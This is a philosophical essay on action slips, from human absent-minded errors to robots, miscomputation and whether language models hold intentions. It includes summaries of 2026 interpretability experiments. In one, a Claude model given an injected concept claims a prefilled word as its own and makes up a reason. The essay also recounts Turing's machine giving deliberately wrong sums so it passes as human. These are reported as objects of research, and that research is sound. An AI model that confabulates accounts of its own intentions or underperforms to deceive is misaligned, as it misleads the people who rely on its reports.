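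"He was thinking about work" seems to excuse the driver without mentioning a stored plan, but it only works if thinking about work interfered with something. Moore and Botterill argue against Schwitzgebel that if other factors can interfere with a stereotype, something must normally produce it. Whatever normally makes the driver turn off, answer "the fish store" when asked where he is going, and feel surprised to find himself at home looks very much like an inner cause.

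The dispositionalist can accept the inner cause and still reject representations. In *Why Behaviorism and Anti-Representationalism Are Untenable*, Schlosser explains how one disposition can keep another from showing. A disposition has a causal basis, the physical properties that underlie it, as the structure of a glass underlies its fragility. Someone disposed to fall asleep when tired may lie awake after too much coffee because the basis of one disposition interferes with the basis of the other, though he is still disposed to fall asleep. Similarly, whatever underlies the driver's habit could block whatever underlies his disposition to take the exit.

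So it is hard to state the excuse fully without an inner cause, but the cause does not have to be about fish.

Schlosser has a separate argument that intentions must represent their goals. A person who has just decided to move to another town may have no idea how to go about it, so no particular kind of behaviour corresponds to her intention yet. But this argument is only about dispositions to behave, and Schwitzgebel also includes dispositions to think and feel. Someone who has decided to move will probably wonder where to go, read advertisements for flats with new interest, and feel disappointed if the plan falls through.

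### Storage and access

In 2018, Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum defended stored beliefs against dispositionalism. They distinguished failing to store a belief from failing to access it, a point Moore and Botterill take up. Suppose you knew someone called Konstantin at university and can't recall his name twenty years later, but pick it out at once from a list. Moore and Botterill take this to show that the name was still stored. A dispositionalist can say that you match the stereotype less closely than you used to, but this doesn't explain why the list helps.

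They also object that Schwitzgebel treats very different cases alike. Someone who feels sure in church that there is a higher power, but doubts it in a debate, probably has conflicting beliefs. Ben may have them too, if an old belief that the bridge is his best route still controlled his driving. Or he may have been too sleepy to access the new belief and fallen back on habit.

Ben made a planning mistake if he acted on an outdated belief, but he slipped if habit took over. A dispositionalist can often tell these apart by considering more of his dispositions. Suppose his wife had rung him at a red light and asked about his route. "Over the bridge, of course" would suggest a mistaken belief, and "Oh no, the bridge!" would suggest a slip. But Moore and Botterill can also explain why he would give one answer rather than the other.

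The way people recover from slips gives representationalists some further support. When a passenger asks the driver where he is going, the driver gives the right answer, looks for a place to turn round, feels foolish, and remembers that the store shuts at seven. We would expect all these dispositions to return together after a single question if they depend on one stored plan that the question has made active again. A dispositionalist can list them, but needs something they have in common to explain why they return together.

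Schwitzgebel can reply that perhaps people get the dispositions that make up a belief by having the right representations, which would then merely implement those dispositions. He could accept everything that Norman or Cooper and Shallice say about schemas, adding only that the intention is the overall pattern of dispositions and not the item in memory that helps to produce it.

Schwitzgebel thinks this reply concedes too much, though, because the inner workings may not match beliefs as we ordinarily describe them. The driver believes that the store is off the main road, that the next exit leads to it, and that going straight on will not get him there. Does the driver store all three beliefs, or store one and work out the others from it? If one, which? The network that learned to make coffee and tea had no separate unit for any subtask, and beliefs might be spread out in the same way. Schwitzgebel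 also imagines aliens who act and feel as we do but have quite different insides. He would rather say that they have beliefs than wait for someone to examine those insides.

The question about the three beliefs challenges the view that beliefs are separate sentences in the head. It is less of a problem for Moore and Botterill, who argue that people store information in several formats, including maps. The driver could read all three facts about the store from a single map. The alien example is harder to dismiss. If an alien drove past its exit and then reacted as if it had made a mistake, it would be odd to deny that it had slipped just because it had no schemas.

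Moore and Botterill's main objection to dispositionalism is an older one, that what a belief leads someone to do depends on what else she believes and wants. Most people who thought a cup contained hemlock would leave it alone, but Socrates drank it. Someone who believes it is 6:30 in the morning may turn over and go back to sleep, or leap out of bed to catch a train. Moore and Botterill conclude that most beliefs have no characteristic pattern of behaviour. They compare defining a belief by its effects to defining the distance between two places by how long the journey takes on different kinds of transport.

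This argument is persuasive about beliefs. The driver's belief about where the store is does not dispose him to go anywhere until he wants something from it. The argument is less persuasive about intentions, because someone who intends to go to the fish store will normally go there unless something prevents it. Since the driver's error depends on his intention, a dispositionalist could concede the point about belief and still explain why he slipped.

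### Does the intention have to be an inner cause?

Many philosophers and psychologists follow Davidson in thinking that when we explain what someone did by what she believed, we name an inner cause that produced the action. Curry reviews the evidence and finds none showing that ordinary people think of beliefs this way. He relies on a distinction between causal dependence, where one event would not have happened without another, and causal production, where one event helps to bring about another, for example as part of a mechanism.

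Curry's example is a niece who freely confesses to her mother that she did something wrong. She would not have confessed without believing that her mother loved her unconditionally. Knowing this helps us understand her, even if we have no view about the mechanism that produced the confession. Curry does not deny that such mechanisms exist, and he accepts that cognitive scientists can use everyday talk of belief as a model for them. He questions only what people mean when they talk this way.

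The fish-store case is awkward for an account based on dependence. If the driver had never thought of fish, he would have driven home on the same road at the same time. So his drive home did not depend on his intention to buy fish, although he was acting on that intention when he set off. A representationalist can use the stronger kind of causation and say that the intention helped to produce the drive, even though his usual intention to go home would have produced the same drive.

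Curry could answer that people call the drive a mistake because it clashes with the rest of the driver's day, whatever produced it. Other slips, such as pouring orange juice on cereal, also fit the weaker kind of causation better, because they would not have happened without the intention. One missed exit is not enough to support a theory of causation, but the case shows that an intention can matter to a slip without making any difference to the route.

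### The boy with the lemonade

Interpretationists judge what a person intends from their behaviour as a whole. In the philosopher Daniel Dennett's version, the driver intends to buy fish if treating him as a rational agent with that intention best predicts and explains his behaviour, even if no one is there to interpret it. What he said at lunch, the road he took and his annoyance in the driveway are all evidence of the intention, and they easily outweigh one missed turn.

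The philosopher Stephen Stich objected that people are not always rational, and that we don't stop attributing beliefs to them when they aren't. He and Dennett debated the case of a boy who sells lemonade at 12 cents a glass. A customer gives him a quarter, and he hands back a dime and a penny. He seems to believe all of the following:

- The customer paid 25 cents for a 12-cent drink.
- 25 − 12 = 13.
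- A dime and a penny make 11 cents.
- He has given the right change.

A fully rational agent would not believe all of these at once. Stich argues that we can easily describe the boy in common-sense terms, by saying what he believes and adding that he made a mistake. If so, someone can have beliefs without being as rational as Dennett's theory requires.

Dennett replied that common-sense judgments about the case are less certain than they seem. We can predict that the boy will blush and hand over two more cents when the customer points out the error, but it is less clear what he believed beforehand. He may have misread the coins, got the subtraction wrong, or not been thinking about the amount at all. If nothing he did or would do favours one of these explanations, Dennett sees no reason to think that one of them must be correct.

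The answer would decide whether the boy slipped. He slipped if he worked out 13 cents and absent-mindedly picked up the wrong coins, but he made a planning mistake if he thought that 25 − 12 was 11. An interpretationist has to accept that in some cases there may be no fact about which kind of mistake it was.

Dennett explains the error by switching from what he calls the intentional stance to the design stance. We take the intentional stance when we predict what someone will do by asking what would be rational given her beliefs and desires. When that fails, we can take the design stance and ask how the system is built and where it tends to go wrong. From the intentional stance, we would predict that the driver will take the exit. Since he didn't, we turn to his habits and limited attention, much as someone whose calculator gives a strange answer stops thinking about arithmetic and checks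 the battery. This is a version of the earlier distinction between reasons and mechanisms, and Norman's theory is a design-stance explanation.

A representationalist will point out that Norman's design contains stored intentions. Dennett can accept that the design has parts that store information while denying that each belief or intention has its own separate part. He gives the example of a chess program that, according to the designer of a rival program, thought it should get its queen out early. This description was useful for predicting the program's moves, but nothing in the program stated that rule, and the tendency came from many other rules working together.

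Some of the driver's attitudes, such as his preference for quiet roads, may be like this. His intention to buy fish seems different, because he formed it at lunch and it will be gone by bedtime. It is more like a particular move the program has chosen, and the program normally has to keep a record of such a move until it plays it.

### Dispositions to make mistakes

In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), the philosopher Saul Kripke argued that dispositions can't determine what someone means. Imagine a woman who has never added numbers as large as 57. Asked for 68 plus 57, she says 125. Kripke asks what makes it true that she had always meant addition by "plus", and not a strange function he calls quus:

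*x* quus *y* = *x* + *y* if both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise.

All her earlier answers fit both functions. Her disposition to say 125 rather than 5 doesn't show that she meant addition, because people are also disposed to make mistakes, and machines can break down. Another woman might mean addition but regularly forget to carry.

| Problem | Addition | Quus | Adding without carrying |
|---|---|---|---|
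| 12 and 13 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 31 and 26 | 57 | 57 | 57 |
| 68 and 57 | 125 | 5 | 115 |

If the second woman's dispositions fix what she means by "plus", she means the function in the last column rather than addition, and 115 is the right answer. On such a theory, nobody who acts as she is disposed to act could make a mistake. Kripke concludes that we can predict what a person will say from her dispositions, but what she ought to say depends on what she means by her words.

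The same argument applies to the driver in the worked example. He was disposed to take the exit if he had thought of the fish in the last six minutes or so, and to drive home if he hadn't. If his intention is nothing more than this disposition, then he intended to go to the fish store if he had thought of it recently and home otherwise, and he carried out his intention perfectly. Nobody intends anything like that, but this conditional intention fits his dispositions at the exit better than "go to the fish store" does.

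Dispositionalists usually answer that only the dispositions people have under ideal conditions count. If the second woman were rested and had time to check her sum, she would carry. If the driver were fully alert, he would take the exit. What they do when tired or distracted can then count as error.

Kripke doubts that anyone can say what the ideal conditions are without circular reasoning. If they are the conditions under which the woman gives the correct sum, we have already assumed that she means addition. If they are a good night's sleep and a quiet room, nothing guarantees that she will carry, since some people fail to carry even when they are wide awake. Some numbers are also so long that she would die before she finished reading them, and it is unclear what she would say about them under any conditions.

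The driver's case has a similar difficulty. Suppose ideal conditions include a reminder, so that his intention is whatever he would do if a passenger mentioned fish. He would turn off at the exit. But a man who was going home on purpose might also turn off, because the mention of fish made him want some. Both men are disposed to turn off when fish is mentioned, so this disposition doesn't distinguish the man who was about to slip from the one who wasn't.

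Schwitzgebel's wider range of dispositions helps here, because one man would say "I nearly forgot" and the other would say "Why not?" These answers can also be wrong, since people can be mistaken about what they intended a few minutes ago. A dispositionalist could look at everything the driver is disposed to do, say and feel, and count whatever fits worst with the rest as an error. This seems to work for one missed exit in an otherwise coherent day, though it brings the dispositionalist close to Dennett's view. It works less well for the woman who never carries, because her errors are as regular as her correct answers.

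Representationalists can say that the driver stores a plan with the content "go to the fish store", but they also need to explain why the plan has that content rather than "go to the fish store if I think of it in time, and otherwise go home". They can't explain this by the plan's effects alone, because on some evenings the plan starts a drive that ends at his house. Adding a second stored instruction about how to read the first would only raise the same question about the second.

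Fodor, a leading defender of stored representations, worked for years on how a representation can be mistaken. Suppose that a person has an inner symbol for horses, and that a cow seen on a dark night sometimes sets it off. A theory must explain why the symbol means "horse" and not "horse or cow in the dark". Fodor's answer was that the mistakes depend on the correct uses. Cows set off the symbol only because horses do, but horses would still set it off if cows never did. Critics have asked what makes this dependence hold, and whether we could establish it without already knowing what the symbol means. Teleosemantic theories appeal instead to biological function, which depends on history. They therefore imply that a chance duplicate of the driver, which would lack that history, would have no intentions to depart from.

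Slips do not help representationalists with this problem. To call the drive a slip, we must assume that the driver intended to go to the store, and every view discussed here except crude behaviourism allows for this intention. These views differ on what keeps the intention in place while he drives the other way: a stored plan, his remaining dispositions, or the sense we can make of his day as a whole.

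If the driver's answer to a passenger and his turn at the exit depend on the same lasting change in his brain, it would be natural to call that change a stored intention. Schwitzgebel could still accept it as the way the driver's dispositions happen to be implemented. He and the representationalists would then agree about why the driver came home without fish, but disagree about which part of the explanation to call his intention.

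## What would a machine need in order to slip?

Engineers can often find something close to an intention in a machine because they know what it stores and where, whereas nobody can look inside the driver's head to see where he meant to go. Even then, they may not be able to tell whether the goal is the machine's or its designer's.

The article that introduced Turing's imitation game (Turing, 1950) also discussed the already familiar claim that machines cannot make mistakes. In the game, an interrogator tries to tell a machine from a person by asking typed questions. Critics thought the machine would give itself away by never getting a sum wrong. Turing replied that a machine programmed for the game would give some wrong answers on purpose. In his sample exchange, the answer to 34,957 plus 70,764 comes after a pause of about 30 seconds and is 100 too low. A machine that gave this answer to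 fool the interrogator would not have slipped, because it would have done what it was trying to do.

Turing thought the critics had confused two kinds of mistake. An error of functioning occurs when a mechanical or electrical fault makes a machine behave differently from how it was designed to. Philosophers like to ignore such faults and discuss abstract machines, mathematical fictions that cannot break. An error of conclusion occurs when a machine produces a false statement, such as a false equation or English sentence, so it is possible only if the machine's output means something. The machine might type "0 = 1" over and over, or it might generalise from what it has observed and sometimes get a false result from a reasonable method. Turing mentions English children who decide that everybody speaks English.

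The fish-store driver's error fits neither description well. His brain may have been working properly, and he drew no false conclusion about the roads. Slips of the tongue come closer to errors of conclusion, since they can produce a false sentence. The woman who called scissors a hair comb said something false, but she had not concluded that they were a comb. Turing's definition depends only on the output, so it puts her in the same class as someone who can't tell scissors from combs.

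### Who decides that a machine is broken?

Kripke argued that even errors of functioning, such as those caused by a melted wire, cannot be identified from the physical machine alone. In his book on Wittgenstein, he considers someone who says that by "plus" she means whatever function her adding machine computes. Real machines break, so she has to discount the answers it gives when it is faulty. According to Kripke, which answers those are depends on the program its designer had in mind, and a designer might even have wanted the gears to slip.

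Feser (2012) argues in *Kripke contra computationalism* that a machine with a stuck gear could be working correctly relative to an eccentric program, in which case a gear that turned freely would be the malfunction. So the doubt about whether a person means addition or quus by "plus" also applies to adding machines.

Dewhurst (2020), in *There Is No Such Thing As Miscomputation*, has a simpler example, an electronic gate whose sensitivity changes. Suppose that the gate has two inputs, each at 0 or 5 volts, and switches on when their sum exceeds a threshold. (The voltages are invented.)

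| Inputs | Sum | Threshold at 7.5 volts | Threshold at 2.5 volts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | Off | Off |
| 0 and 5 | 5 | Off | On |
| 5 and 5 | 10 | On | On |

With the higher threshold, the device is an AND gate, which needs both inputs. If heat damage lowers the threshold, it becomes an OR gate, which needs only one. An engineer who wanted an AND gate would throw it away, but one who had wanted an OR gate could say the heat had repaired it.

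Kripke also used this argument against functionalism, the view that something is a mental state because of the role it plays, much like a state of a computing machine. If a machine's program depends on what its designer intended, it is unclear what could determine a person's program, since nobody designed people. According to Burgess (2016), Kripke did not define functionalism precisely in his talk on the subject, and complained that its defenders, apart from David Lewis, had been unclear about it themselves.

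A malfunction can depend on people's intentions and still be real. *The Metaphysics of Malfunction* argues that a telephone's malfunction is as much a part of the world as the telephone itself, which must have an intended function to be a telephone.

This seems right about telephones, but a broken telephone fails only by the standard of the people who make and use it. To slip, a machine needs a standard of its own, as the driver had when he failed to do what he himself intended.

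### A standard that belongs to the machine

Training might give part of a machine a function. Turing suggested building a "child machine" that would tend to repeat whatever came before a reward signal and avoid whatever came before a punishment. A part of such a machine may have survived because it led to rewards, much as the driver's routine survived because it got him home. On a history-based theory of function, that gives the part something it is supposed to do, even if the engineer never knew the part existed.

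The same history can fit more than one standard, though. Buda, Manganini and Primiero (2025), in *A Philosophical Framework for Data-Driven Miscomputations*, discuss a program that learned to tell pictures of wolves from pictures of dogs. The wolves in its training pictures often stood in snow, and researchers found that the program relied on the background. If it now classifies a picture of a dog in the snow as a wolf, the designers will call this an error. But training kept the part of the program that responds to snow because it responded to snow, and it has done the same thing here.

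Buda and colleagues argue that a trained model has no specification of its own, because its function emerges from the training data. They therefore assess the model together with its training data and learning procedure. They call it an error of justification when the model gives the right answer for the wrong reason. A slip is nearly the reverse, since the driver had everything he needed to act correctly but did the wrong thing.

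Training also cannot determine what a machine is trying to do today. If engineers reward a delivery robot for reaching whatever destination it receives, a stored goal, not its training history, determines where it should go this afternoon.

Suppose the robot keeps its destination in memory, plans a route to it, and turns back if it detects that it is somewhere else. A thief changes the destination from the owner's warehouse to his own garage. If the robot still drives to the warehouse out of habit, it does what its owner wants but misses its stored goal. Driving to the garage would achieve that goal but fail the owner, so the robot's goal can't simply be its owner's intention. Dewhurst makes a related point about computer viruses. A virus causes a malfunction relative to the infected computer, but the system is working well relative to whoever designed the virus.

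Kripke's doubt about what fixes the content of a plan applies to the robot's destination as much as to the driver's. One answer is that the robot's destination is fixed by how it plans, reports where it is going and turns back, and by the history of the code that does these things. Someone who thinks similar facts are enough for the driver but not for the robot has to name something else that fixes what people mean, such as consciousness.

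### Can a computer miscompute?

Philosophers of computing debate whether a machine can make errors of its own. They ask whether a computer can miscompute, which means carrying out a computation wrongly rather than not computing at all.

Gualtiero Piccinini, as Dewhurst summarises him, holds that a computer is a mechanism whose function is to transform strings of digits according to a rule. A digit is any state that the machine's parts can detect and process, such as a range of voltages, and its material doesn't matter. A system miscomputes when it fails at any step of the procedure it is supposed to follow, including producing the correct output. Piccinini counts many things as miscomputation, including departures from the designer's intentions, from the blueprint and from what the manufacturer actually built, as well as bad programming and incorrect use.

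In *Miscomputation*, Fresco and Primiero (2013) sort errors by the level at which they arise, from the system's purpose down to its hardware. The table adapts an example they later developed with the philosopher Luciano Floridi, a program that calculates factorials (the factorial of 3 is 3 × 2 × 1 = 6).

| Level | What belongs there | A possible error |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Find the factorial of a whole number | The designer misunderstands what the client wants |
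| Function | From whole numbers to whole numbers | Defining it for all real numbers |
| Algorithm | Return 1 for 0; otherwise multiply *n* by the factorial of *n* − 1 | Adding instead of multiplying, so that 3 gives 7 |
| Code | Instructions in a programming language | A missing bracket |
| Hardware | Enough working memory | A memory chip fails |

Fresco and Primiero use the word "slip" for errors of syntax or meaning in the code, which programming tools usually catch before the program runs. A missing bracket may well result from an action slip by the programmer, but none of these errors is an action slip by the program.

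In *On malfunctioning software*, Floridi, Fresco and Primiero (2014) argue that software cannot malfunction as hardware can. They distinguish dysfunction, in which an artefact fails to do what it should, from misfunction, in which it may do its job but also has unwanted side effects. A screwdriver with a worn tip is dysfunctional because it works worse than others of its type. A copy of a program can't be worse than other copies in this way, because they all contain the same instructions. The fault lies in the hardware if one copy behaves differently from the rest, and in the design if they all misbehave.

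Floridi and colleagues' example of a bad design is a 2008 update to the online game *EVE Online*. One of its files had the same name as a file the operating system needed to start, and several thousand computers would not start. Every copy of the update had this flaw, so there were no normal copies to compare it with. In their view, a whole type of software can misfunction only in a loose sense, when it has a harmful side effect that a comparable program could avoid.

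Buda and colleagues describe a recent objection that modern software involves too many people and activities for its designers to control it completely. They accept this but complain that the critics end up shifting the blame to other software engineers.

Dewhurst goes further and denies that anything miscomputes. Design errors are the fault of designers, manufacturers, programmers or users. A machine that catches fire has stopped computing. And a damaged AND gate that now behaves as an OR gate computes OR perfectly well, because it follows the rule built into its present structure. It has no access to the rule its designer had in mind. (In 2014 he had still counted physical faults of this last kind as miscomputations.)

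Tucker (2018), in *How to Explain Miscomputation*, offers a way to keep the category of miscomputation. What a system computes depends only on its own structure, while what it should compute depends at least partly on something outside it, such as a designer's intentions or the larger system it belongs to. The damaged gate computes OR and should compute AND, so it miscomputes. Tucker imagines three devices that should all respond to the input 0,0 with 0. The first does, the second produces a different output, and the third is too broken to produce any output. Only the second miscomputes, because the first computes correctly and the third isn't computing.

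Dewhurst accepts that such mismatches occur but would not call them computational errors, so the two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. More importantly for slips, he excuses the gate because it has no access to the standard it violates. A robot that stores its destination does have that access, so it might still slip even if Dewhurst is right that gates never miscompute.

### Four machines that go wrong

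The driver's case suggests what a machine would need in order to slip. It must store a goal that governs what it is doing. It must also have a way of producing output that doesn't need the goal to guide every step. Its output must then depart from the goal while the goal is still in place. As with people, it must also have been able to act correctly at the time.

| Machine | Stored goal | Separate route to output | Departure from that goal |
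|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat with a stuck switch | The temperature setting | No | Yes |
| Program with a bug | None | No | Only from the programmer's goal |
| Robot with a practised routine | The destination | Yes | Yes |
| Chatbot that names the wrong city | Disputed | Possibly | From the truth, but perhaps not from a goal |

Suppose the thermostat is set to 20 degrees, its switch sticks in the "on" position, and the room reaches 27. The setting is a very simple kind of stored goal, and the temperature no longer matches it. But the thermostat can control the furnace only through that switch, so the overheating is a mechanical failure rather than a slip, as when a driver's steering locks.

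A more elaborate thermostat could come closer to slipping. Imagine one that has learned to turn on the heating at six every weekday. Its owner goes on holiday and sets it to keep the house at 10 degrees. On Monday at six, the learned schedule starts the heating anyway, and an hour later the thermostat checks the setting and turns it off. Nothing has jammed, and the setting was in memory throughout.

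The buggy program comes from Floridi and colleagues. It should multiply two whole numbers, but through an oversight it adds them. Given 2 and 2, it prints 4, which happens to be right, but given 3 and 4, it prints 7. The goal of multiplying exists in the programmer's head and perhaps in a document, but not in the program. The programmer slipped if she knew the right symbol but typed the wrong one.

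She might add a second part that looks up the correct product and prints a warning when the answer differs. The program would then store a standard and detect the error. But the part that produces the answers would still not be trying to multiply, because a stored standard is a goal only if it guides what the machine does.

The robot is a better candidate. Suppose it has carried clean sheets to Ward 3 of a hospital several hundred times. Today a nurse sends it to Ward 5, and it stores that destination. Its planner works out the route from a map, which takes half a second when the processor is busy. A learned routine supplies the usual turn at once. To keep the robot from blocking the corridor, its designers made it follow the routine whenever the planner takes longer than 0.3 seconds. At the junction the planner takes too long, so the robot turns towards Ward 3. At the door it compares its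 position with its stored destination and turns round.

This case meets all three conditions, but neither of Turing's kinds of error covers it, because no part is faulty and the map is correct. On a natural reading of Piccinini's definition, the robot did not miscompute either, because it followed every step of its program, including the rule about late answers.

Small changes to what happens inside the robot would make it a different error.

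| What happened inside | Kind of error |
|---|---|
| The destination is Ward 5, but the routine chooses the turn | Slip |
| The destination is Ward 5, but the map has the two wards the wrong way round | Planning mistake |
| The nurse's request was lost, so the destination is still Ward 3 | Failure to receive the request; the robot reaches its stored goal |
| The destination is Ward 5, but a wheel jams and swings the robot the other way | Malfunction |

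Someone in Ward 3 would see the same result each time, a robot with sheets that nobody there asked for. An engineer could tell the cases apart by checking the robot's destination, map and wheels, and the record of which process chose the turn.

The robot's wrong turn is still an error, even if its designers accepted occasional wrong turns when they wrote the rule about late answers. People can accept in advance that errors will happen without making them correct. Amaya says much the same about human habits, which save attention but cause some slips.

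It is harder to say whether the robot's turn was inadvertent. If "inadvertent" means only that no process registered the departure at the time, then it was. If it means a lapse of awareness, a machine that is never aware of anything cannot have one, and the robot's turn closely resembles a slip but is not one.

The chatbot is the most difficult of the four. Asked for the capital of Australia, it answers "Sydney". This is an error of conclusion in Turing's sense, since the answer is false. But several things could lie behind it:

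- Training left the model with the wrong information, so the answer is more like a planning mistake.
- The model carries the information that the capital is Canberra, but a strong association between "Australia" and "Sydney" produced the word anyway. This could be a slip, if the model also had the goal of naming the capital.
- The user had asked for the answers of a bad geography student, so "Sydney" is what the model was supposed to say.

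Chance could also be responsible. Many chatbots choose each word partly at random, using the probabilities the model assigns. If a model gives "Canberra" 90% and "Sydney" 8%, it will say "Sydney" about once in twelve attempts. The high figure for "Canberra" suggests that the model could have given the right answer, but a random draw is not much like a habit. The figures also don't show that the model had a goal. An engineer can't look up a goal as she can with the robot, because the network has no labelled place for one.

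### When is it right to say that a machine intends something?

In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), the computer scientist John McCarthy argued that it is legitimate to say a machine has a belief or an intention when this conveys the same information about the machine as it would about a person. He considered it useful when it helps us understand how the machine works, predict what it will do, or repair or improve it.

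McCarthy applied this to a simple thermostat, which he thought could have three beliefs: that the room is too cold, too hot, or all right. In his account, its goal is that the room should be all right, and it has no other beliefs, not even about whether the heating is on. He admitted that describing a single thermostat this way helps little when we know how it works. It helps more with thermostats in general, because they measure temperature in different ways but have the same beliefs.

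He also gave an example from his own house, which had several thermostats. One day it was too hot upstairs because a controller had tried to shut off the hot water, but a valve was stuck. The upstairs thermostat did not mistakenly believe that it was cold there, nor did the one at the furnace mistakenly believe that the water was too cold. This is roughly the stuck-switch case, and describing it in terms of beliefs and attempts distinguishes a false belief from a correct attempt that failed because a part was broken. Identifying slips in machines requires similar distinctions.

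The philosopher John Searle objected in 1980 that the study of the mind begins with the fact that people have beliefs and thermostats don't, and that any theory denying this is thereby refuted. McCarthy could answer that he had ascribed only three beliefs to the thermostat and none of the rest of a mental life. But McCarthy judged a description by what we learn from it, while Searle wanted to know whether it is literally true. Searle's question also matters to anyone who thinks that a slip requires a real intention.

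Philosophers now have a similar disagreement about language models, the systems behind chatbots. In *Going Whole Hog* (2025), Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue that these systems have beliefs, desires and intentions in the full sense. They start with what the systems do as a whole, such as answering questions and making suggestions, and infer the states these activities require. We do the same with people, whose brains we rarely inspect. If the argument works, "Sydney" could be a slip whatever the network looks like inside.

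Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein are more cautious in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024). Drawing on research into what the networks encode, they argue that language models satisfy key conditions for internal representation on several philosophical theories. Beliefs and intentions also require stable dispositions to act, and Goldstein and Levinstein find the evidence for such dispositions in language models inconclusive. This matters for slips because a network could represent that Canberra is the capital without intending to say so.

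Murray Shanahan argues in *Talking About Large Language Models* that a bare language model does not really know or believe anything. Its basic task is to produce likely continuations of a text, and people easily mistake this for belief because the text is fluent. He allows that this may not hold for larger systems that contain such a model and interact with the world.

In a 2023 article on role play, Shanahan and two colleagues use the game of twenty questions to show how a chatbot can appear to have a settled intention when it doesn't. A person who says she has thought of an object normally has one in mind, but a chatbot may just be producing answers that are consistent with its earlier ones. If the user regenerates the final answer, the chatbot may name a different object that also fits. In that case no object was settled on beforehand, so the chatbot can't have slipped by naming the wrong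 one.

This is a strong objection to assuming that a chatbot has a goal whenever it talks as if it had one, though it doesn't show that language models never have goals. The object in the game is hidden, and a chatbot that writes nothing down may have nowhere to keep it. But an instruction in the conversation, or a plan the model has written out, remains available at every later step.

David Chalmers has suggested a way to postpone the dispute. He says a system has "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires" if its behaviour supports interpreting it as having beliefs and desires, whether or not it actually has them. We could then speak of quasi-slips. This avoids claims about consciousness, but we would still need evidence that one interpretation fits better than another. An apology provides little such evidence. A chatbot that says "Sorry, I meant Canberra" sounds like a person who has caught her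 own slip, but chatbots also sometimes retract correct answers when a user sounds doubtful.

A longer task would provide better evidence. Suppose a user asks a chatbot to arrange a trip to the capital of Australia. It writes "Canberra" at the top of its plan, finds flights to Canberra, and then searches for hotels in Sydney. The plan states a goal that anyone can read, and the hotel search departs from it. But the written word "Canberra" might have no influence on the later steps. Someone could test this by changing only that word to "Perth" and seeing whether the flights change.

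## Do language models check their output against an earlier intention?

Any plan that a chatbot hasn't written down would have to be in its internal states. Researchers can change those states as well as the text, and two 2026 studies did this to find out what a model relies on when it says whether it meant to say something.

A language model writes in tokens, each a word or part of a word. The network takes in all the text so far and gives every possible next token a probability. A separate step then picks one, usually partly at random, and adds it to the text. The process then repeats.

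At each token, the network computes long lists of numbers, called activations, in dozens of successive layers. It stores some of the results, and the computations for later tokens can use them. So a result the network computed while processing the question can still influence the end of the answer.

A language model processes a conversation as one long text with labels for the user's and the assistant's turns. Someone with access to that text can write part of the assistant's turn and let the model continue from there. The inserted text is called a prefill.

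### Inserting a word and its concept

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested Claude models, which his employer, Anthropic, makes. He gave the model a sentence, such as "The painting hung crookedly on the wall", and told it to say immediately what word it thought of. He then prefilled its answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread". When he asked whether it had meant to say that or had said it by accident, the model typically answered that it was an accident.

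That answer could come from the text alone, since any reader can see that "bread" has little to do with a crooked painting. But the model could also use its activations from before the word appeared, which contain a prediction of what it was about to say. Lindsey calls this prediction the model's "intention".

To test whether the earlier activations matter, he changed them. He recorded the model's activations just before it responded to "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average of its activations for the same request about 100 other words. The resulting list of numbers roughly represents the concept of bread. He added this list to the model's activations on the tokens of the painting sentence, without changing the text. If the model checks the inserted word against its earlier activations, it should now accept "bread" more often.

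Claude Opus 4.1 did so. In one example, it claimed the word as its own and made up a reason for thinking of it. Lindsey repeated the test with 50 random pairs of sentences and words, at five injection strengths and across a range of layers. A second Claude model judged whether each reply disowned the word.

| Concept injected | Where | How often Opus 4.1 disowned the word |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | Usually |
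| The inserted word | On the sentence, before the word | Less often |
| A random other word | On the sentence, before the word | More often than with the matching concept |
| The inserted word | On the question, after the word | No similar reduction |

Lindsey shows the rates in graphs and doesn't give them as numbers. The effect was strongest slightly past the middle layer. Of the nine publicly released models he tested, Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the largest reductions, though many of the others showed some.

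In the controls, injecting a random concept did not work as well as injecting the matching one, so the effect can't be explained by any disturbance making the model more agreeable. Injecting the matching concept after the word also failed, though it should have worked if the injection only made the model more inclined to talk about bread. The model's answer therefore depends on what its activations represented before the word appeared.

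Those activations may not have amounted to an intention to say "bread". Lindsey added the concept to the tokens of the sentence, so he may have made the sentence itself seem related to bread. The model could then have judged "bread" a reasonable response without any record of planning to say it. He measured whether the model could still copy out the sentence, but a person can copy a sentence perfectly while associating it with something it doesn't mention.

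Lindsey's own explanation is that a narrow mechanism may estimate how likely the word was, given the earlier activations. He warns that he used only one or a few prompts for each experiment, and that models never encounter injected concepts in training.

### Choosing a topic before the first word

In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) looked for an intention they had not injected. They gave a model open requests, such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting", and tested whether it had settled on a food before it began to write.

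Researchers compared a base model, which had learned only to predict text, with a version that had received further training as an assistant. Each model answered eight open requests 50 times. For every request, the assistant chose its most common topic more often than the base model chose its own, and it used fewer topics overall. But this doesn't show when the assistant chose its topic, because a model could start writing without having chosen one and still arrive at the same topic nearly every time.

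For better evidence, the researchers began the answer with a topic the model might not have chosen and measured how uncertain it then became. Their measure was entropy:

*H* = −Σ *p* log *p*,

where *p* is the probability of each possible next token. Suppose a model gives "Canberra" 90%, "Sydney" 8% and "Melbourne" 2%. The entropy is about 0.38 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). If all three were equally likely, it would be 1.10.

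The inserted openings were the model's own words. For example, the researchers asked it to describe haggis, took the first few tokens of its answer ("Haggis is"), and put them after the open request for a food. They compared this with the same opening after the request for haggis, generating ten continuations of each kind. From the sixth token to the 300th, the assistant's average entropy was higher after the open request in all eight domains. (One sentence of the article gives the opposite direction, but the abstract and the figure's caption agree on this one.)

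The base model showed the reverse pattern, perhaps because the opening narrowed a choice it had not yet made. This counts against the explanation that an open request leaves more room for variation, and supports the idea that the assistant had already leaned towards a different topic.

Other experiments test more directly whether such a state guides the text. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) sets two conditions for planning. An internal representation of a later word must cause the model to write that word, and also to write earlier words that lead up to it. Suppose a model represents "Austin" while it processes the word "Texas", and removing this representation stops it from writing "Austin" later. That meets only the first condition. To meet the second, the representation must also help produce a word in between, such as "is".

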